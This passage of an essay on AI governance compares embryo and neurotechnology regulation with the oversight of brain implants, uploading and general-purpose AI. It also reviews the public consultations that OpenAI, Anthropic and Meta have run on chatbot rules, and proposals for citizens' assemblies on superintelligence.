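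### UNESCO on enhancement

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, covered more of these questions in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. Neurotechnology includes any device that measures or alters nervous system activity, from a headband to an implant. UNESCO received more than 8,000 contributions while drafting the recommendation, which its member states adopted in November 2025.

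The recommendation calls for specific safeguards on the enhancement of healthy people, but does not reject enhancement as such. The safeguards should address safety, the freedom to refuse and unequal access. It advises against non-medical use in children and young people because their brains are still developing. It also warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity or build profiles of staff, and insists on explicit consent.

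These concerns resemble those of the Americans who told Pew they expected people to feel pressure to get a brain chip. However, limits on employers would not remove the pressure of competing with colleagues who have one.

The UNESCO recommendation is advice to the people who can authorise changes to human beings, and governments do not have to follow it. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Governments negotiated the text, and it received 8,000 contributions, more than the British dialogue did, but voters cannot remove anyone from office over it.

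### What carries over to brain interfaces

These laws apply regardless of what a developer believes about the future of humanity. The HFEA does consider why a patient wants a particular procedure, and Article 13 allows or forbids an intervention according to its purpose. A legislature could likewise regulate merger or uploading according to purpose, without investigating developers' beliefs.

Much of the British system would suit brain interfaces. Surgeons implant them one patient at a time, regulators already require trials such as Neuralink's, and researchers can follow patients for years. Long follow-up would be especially important for Merge Labs' proposed gene therapy, which users might be unable to undo.

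American doctors may generally use an approved device for a purpose that the regulator never considered. Once a company has permission to sell an implant to paralysed patients, a surgeon might offer it to healthy customers without any legislator having voted on that use. Under the British embryo rules, by contrast, a new purpose needs a new vote. A legislature could adopt the same rule for implants, approving them for treatment first and requiring a separate decision before anyone sold them for enhancement.

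However, such a rule would need to be narrower than the embryo law. Someone else has to decide what doctors may do to an embryo because it cannot consent. Adults can consent to changes in their own brains, so the second vote should concern only the effects on other people.

### Why uploading fits less well and general-purpose AI least

The first step of uploading, scanning the brain, would be easy to license. If the scan destroyed the brain, a doctor who performed it would probably be killing the patient under present law, so nobody could begin without explicit permission. A committee could consider dying volunteers case by case, as the HFEA considers parents.

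A regulator that licensed uploads would have trouble judging the results. Doctors in Newcastle could measure the mitochondria in a baby's blood, but no test could settle whether an upload was the original person or a convincing imitation. Licensing would also become much harder after the first success, because the regulator would have to control copying as well as surgery. A clinic needs a donor, a patient and nine months to produce another baby, but anyone with the file and a large enough computer could run another copy of an upload, possibly in a country with no such law.

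General-purpose AI is a worse fit because there is no patient and no particular purpose to approve. The same model can draft a letter, design a drug and help to build its successor. A government could still require a licence to train or release a powerful model, which might be a very good safety measure, but the licence would be weak evidence that the public had accepted any one of the model's later uses. When Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation, members knew what doctors would do and to whom. A legislature that licensed a general-purpose model would be approving many uses that nobody had yet thought of.

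AI developers also cannot confine the effects to volunteers. A woman in Newcastle who declines mitochondrial donation is almost unaffected by her neighbour's treatment, but a translator who declines to use AI can still lose her job to it. Small trials are also less informative for AI. The outcomes for the eight babies are some guide to the ninth because doctors will repeat roughly the same procedure, but each new generation of AI can do things that the last one could not, so a test of a weaker system may miss the abilities that matter.

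AI with a limited purpose would be easier to authorise. Mustafa Suleyman's plan for systems that are superhuman only in particular fields would let a legislature approve one for designing medicines without also approving one that could run a government. A regulator would have to check that the medical system could do nothing else, which is much harder than checking what kind of embryo a clinic has implanted.

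## Public consultations run by AI companies

AI companies have consulted the public mostly about how a chatbot should talk. OpenAI and Anthropic both began these consultations in 2023, and in each case people outside the company helped to write rules for a model but had no say in whether the company should build it. By contrast, when the British Parliament voted on mitochondrial donation, it decided whether doctors could offer the treatment at all.

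A company could ask the public about its work at four levels:

- Behaviour: how should a model respond to people?
- Release: which models may a company release, and to whom?
- Superintelligence: should anyone build it?
- Aims: what kind of future should AI help to bring about?

### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions" and called the programme a step towards democratic oversight of AGI and ultimately superintelligence.

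The questions were much narrower than that. Teams could choose from a list that included when a chatbot should give medical advice, how it should discuss public figures, and whom an image generator should draw when somebody asks for "a CEO". They could also write their own, but the grants covered only model behaviour. OpenAI set this limit because it could alter a model to follow a recommendation and compare it with the original.

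Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied. Each winner had to involve at least 500 participants but could choose how to recruit them and combine their answers. One team gave people voting tokens to spread across statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Another, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that people of different politics would accept. All the guidelines it produced with American participants, even those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

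Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is manageable when a company is setting a chatbot's rules, because it can rewrite them the next year, but it would be a much worse problem when deciding whether to build superintelligence.

OpenAI told applicants that the experiments were not binding, at least for the time being, and that the answers mattered less than finding better ways to ask. Its January 2024 review of the programme reported no measured effect on any model, but the company announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for putting public opinion into its models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who had advised the programme, was disappointed. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she tells Sam Altman to "finish what you started".

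### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Anthropic's experiment went further, because the company trained a model on the result. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of principles. In the 2023 method, an AI grader picked which of two responses better fitted a principle, and training made the model more likely to respond that way. Anthropic's employees had written the principles. In a policy memo about the experiment, the company acknowledged that a small number of developers were setting AI's values with little opportunity for the public to contribute.

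*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a public consultation that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for large groups to make decisions about technology. They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in the trial runs had submitted confused statements. The screening made the answers more useful but excluded people who had never thought about chatbots.

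The website invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Each person voted on at least 30 short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.

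To combine the votes, the researchers used software called Polis, which sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement *s* then received a score for "group-aware consensus", found by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was 0.723. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.74 and went into the constitution. If 98% of group A but only 60% of group B agreed, it scored 0.59 and was left out, even if group A was so large that 90% of all participants agreed.

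This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which people most disagree. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first. The constitution included neither statement. If the researchers had asked whether AI should ever govern people, every clear answer might have been excluded too, leaving the developers to decide.

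The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, with these results:

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
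| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues found this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's October 2023 account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference in harmlessness and a clear but small difference in bias. The researchers also asked both models whether the Moon landing was faked. The model with the public's constitution explained why the landing was real, and the other declined to answer.

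So the public could change a model without making it less capable. But Anthropic had not agreed to use the public's constitution in any product, and it never replaced its own constitution with the public's. It did take one principle from the experiment in 2024, when it added respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI's Collective Alignment team published its first large exercise in August 2025, on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not read the rulebook.

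An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the rulebook, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

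This had more practical effect than the 2023 grants because OpenAI agreed to change a rulebook it uses. The company also openly acknowledged the limits, including doubts about whether such an automated process was legitimate enough. It still lists collective alignment among its feedback mechanisms, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a large claim for an exercise in which people ranked chatbot replies and OpenAI chose which of their preferences to adopt.

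In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic held no public vote on it, but says that it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people who work at Anthropic as authors, followed by "several Claude models".

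In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Gilad Abiri complains that the new constitution doesn't mention the 2023 experiment, even though the experiment had proved that public participation was possible. Abiri also restates the 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions as 50% divergence. That makes the practical difference sound bigger than it was, since the two models behaved much alike in most tests. But this similarity isn't a good reason to leave the public out, because if consulting people doesn't reduce performance, the company has one fewer excuse for not doing it.

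Anthropic has since heard from far more people. According to Landemore, in 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, all within a single week. The interviewer came closer to asking about aims, but it did not ask participants to choose a policy. The participants were also all customers, so people who avoid Claude because they dislike where AI is heading could not take part.

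Meta's "Community Forums" of 2023 and 2024 involved more discussion. Each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to talk about generative AI, including how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore wants Meta to make the forums permanent.

### Questions that never reached the public

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs its own exercises, called Global Dialogues. No AI company sets the agenda, although the organisation has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several times a year, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. In 2025 the questions covered trust in AI, relationships with chatbots, and how people expected AI to affect matters such as jobs and their sense of purpose. But asking people how they expect AI to affect their sense of purpose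 does not show what future they would authorise.

| Level | Who has asked the public | What the answers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | OpenAI (2023 and 2025), Anthropic (2023), Meta (2023 and 2024) | A model's rules, if the company agreed |
| Release | None of these exercises | – |
| Superintelligence | None of these exercises | – |
| Aims | In part, Anthropic's interviews and Global Dialogues | Nothing directly |

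Pollsters have asked the public whether companies should build superintelligence, but no company in the table has asked this in its own consultation. None has asked people whether they want to merge with machines, upload their minds or hand over control to successors. OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries about AI replies to prompts, but not about its investment in Merge Labs.

Some participants tried to raise larger questions. In Anthropic's experiment, one proposed that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", which is a question about release because it concerns who may use the product. The moderators removed this statement, along with others they judged to be outside the exercise, so the other participants could not vote on it.

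Decisions about release have meanwhile moved to meetings that the public cannot attend. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026 that lets them meet regularly to set safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a joint body to coordinate the testing of models before release. They say they modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, but Austin points out that nobody would supervise the new body, whereas a government agency supervises the securities regulator.

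### Why ask a thousand people when a poll is cheaper

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only broad indications of what the public thinks of a policy. A respondent who has thirty seconds to consider a world without work may be reacting only to the phrase. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who spend several days or weekends on one subject, question experts who disagree, and then make recommendations. Its members could find out what Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of life depends on before deciding how much risk to accept for the chance of living that long.

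A citizens' assembly is a poor way to measure public opinion, because with 150 members, chance alone could easily move a result by eight percentage points. It is more useful for the reasons its members give, and for showing what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a question.

Most of the companies' exercises gave participants little of that time. Anthropic calls its 2023 experiment an "online deliberation process", but participants voted on statements without discussing them, and Huang and colleagues list real deliberation among the improvements for next time. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, people judged each kind of response by itself, so somebody might have approved of erotic content without considering how to keep it away from children. The best argument for public deliberation therefore supports Meta's forums, which included small-group discussions, more than it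 supports the exercises that changed a model.

### Consultation as a substitute for democracy

A company that chooses the questions can leave out the important ones. The organisers of the British dialogue on mitochondrial donation drew similar criticism for omitting egg donation, but Parliament could still raise it in the debate. Nobody had a comparable opportunity to broaden the questions that OpenAI and Anthropic asked.

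A company can also ignore the answers. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes studies of online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. The studies warn that a website can attract plenty of engagement without giving anyone real influence, unless an institution has committed to using the results.

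The companies can reply that a first experiment with an untested method should not be binding, and that a chatbot's tone is a sensible subject for practice. OpenAI also wrote that its grants were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. This defence was good in 2023 but is weaker in 2026, because the methods now work reasonably well and the companies have still not consulted the public on anything more important than how their models behave.

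The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a more fundamental objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI duplicates the work of existing institutions, uses a lot of resources and creates its own moral blind spots. People have limited time for public affairs, and those who can spare a weekend for a consultation are often not those with the most at stake. Consultations could weaken democracy if they take attention and authority away from parliaments and regulators. Himmelreich would prefer to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

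If a senator proposed a law on chatbots, an AI company's lobbyist could reply that the company had already consulted a thousand representative Americans. The consultation could make her law look unnecessary, even though she represents millions of voters who can remove her from office and the thousand Americans answered only the questions they were given. Huang and colleagues themselves warned that their method could distract people from the need for public input into how AI companies are governed, or be wrongly treated as suitable for that purpose.

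Himmelreich's objection works well against a large public consultation on whether a chatbot should be friendly, but less well against one on superintelligence, because existing institutions have mostly not decided the matter and a consultation would duplicate less of their work. The objection is also weak against an assembly that a legislature sets up for its own use. Members of Congress already hear from companies and experts, and they would keep their power to decide if they also heard from 150 informed citizens.

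### What a stronger version would need

A public consultation first needs a convener that does not depend on the AI companies. Landemore, however, thinks the companies' chief executives are best placed to start a worldwide consultation, because no government can reach a billion people in a week. In her plan, AI models would question users everywhere and draft a statement of what people want from AI. Participants would then test the draft in live online discussions, and citizens' assemblies in every country would revise or replace it. She admits that the early stages would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this.

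The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because later generations might be unable to correct a mistake about superintelligence. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found leading AI models often have more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, so they might distort the answers when summarising them. The companies could still help by delivering the invitations, as long as somebody else chose the participants, wrote the questions and published the answers in full. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests one suitable arrangement: an expert body with its own budget for commissioning public deliberation on AI.

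*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, calls for an assembly that is independent of governments as well. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag but will settle for a hare if he expects the others to give up. The United States and China might both slow down if each trusted the other to do so. Inspectors could check the laboratories, but a rival government would not trust inspectors hired by the companies. Landemore and Tang hope that both sides would trust a global assembly as a witness. Beijing would not trust an assembly set up by Congress in that role, but a global assembly could not pass laws, so the two would have to do different jobs.

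Either assembly would need a question about aims, such as "Should the law allow anyone to build an AI that people could not later remove from power?" The members would also need to hear about the alternatives, such as a long delay or systems limited to particular fields. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set limits in advance, so that officials know how far they may go in an emergency. It also suggests that assemblies judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but for superintelligence this review matters far less than the limits.

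After a consultation, someone has to respond to the recommendations. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but he later rejected or weakened many of them. He was entitled to disagree with 150 unelected citizens, but he had promised not to filter their proposals. An AI company could more honestly promise to reply publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal.

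Ireland has linked a public consultation to its legislature. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider the constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. The government had to respond to each recommendation. The assembly recommended major changes, a parliamentary committee examined its report, and in May 2018 the public voted 66% to 34% to remove the ban. The assembly could only advise, and voters who disagreed with its advice could vote against it.

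Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its proposals in 2026, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance, but no legislature has agreed to respond to them. A bill like the one from Sanders and Casar could change that in the United States by prohibiting superintelligence until an independent assembly had considered whether to allow it and Congress had then voted in favour. People in other countries would still need assemblies and votes of their own.
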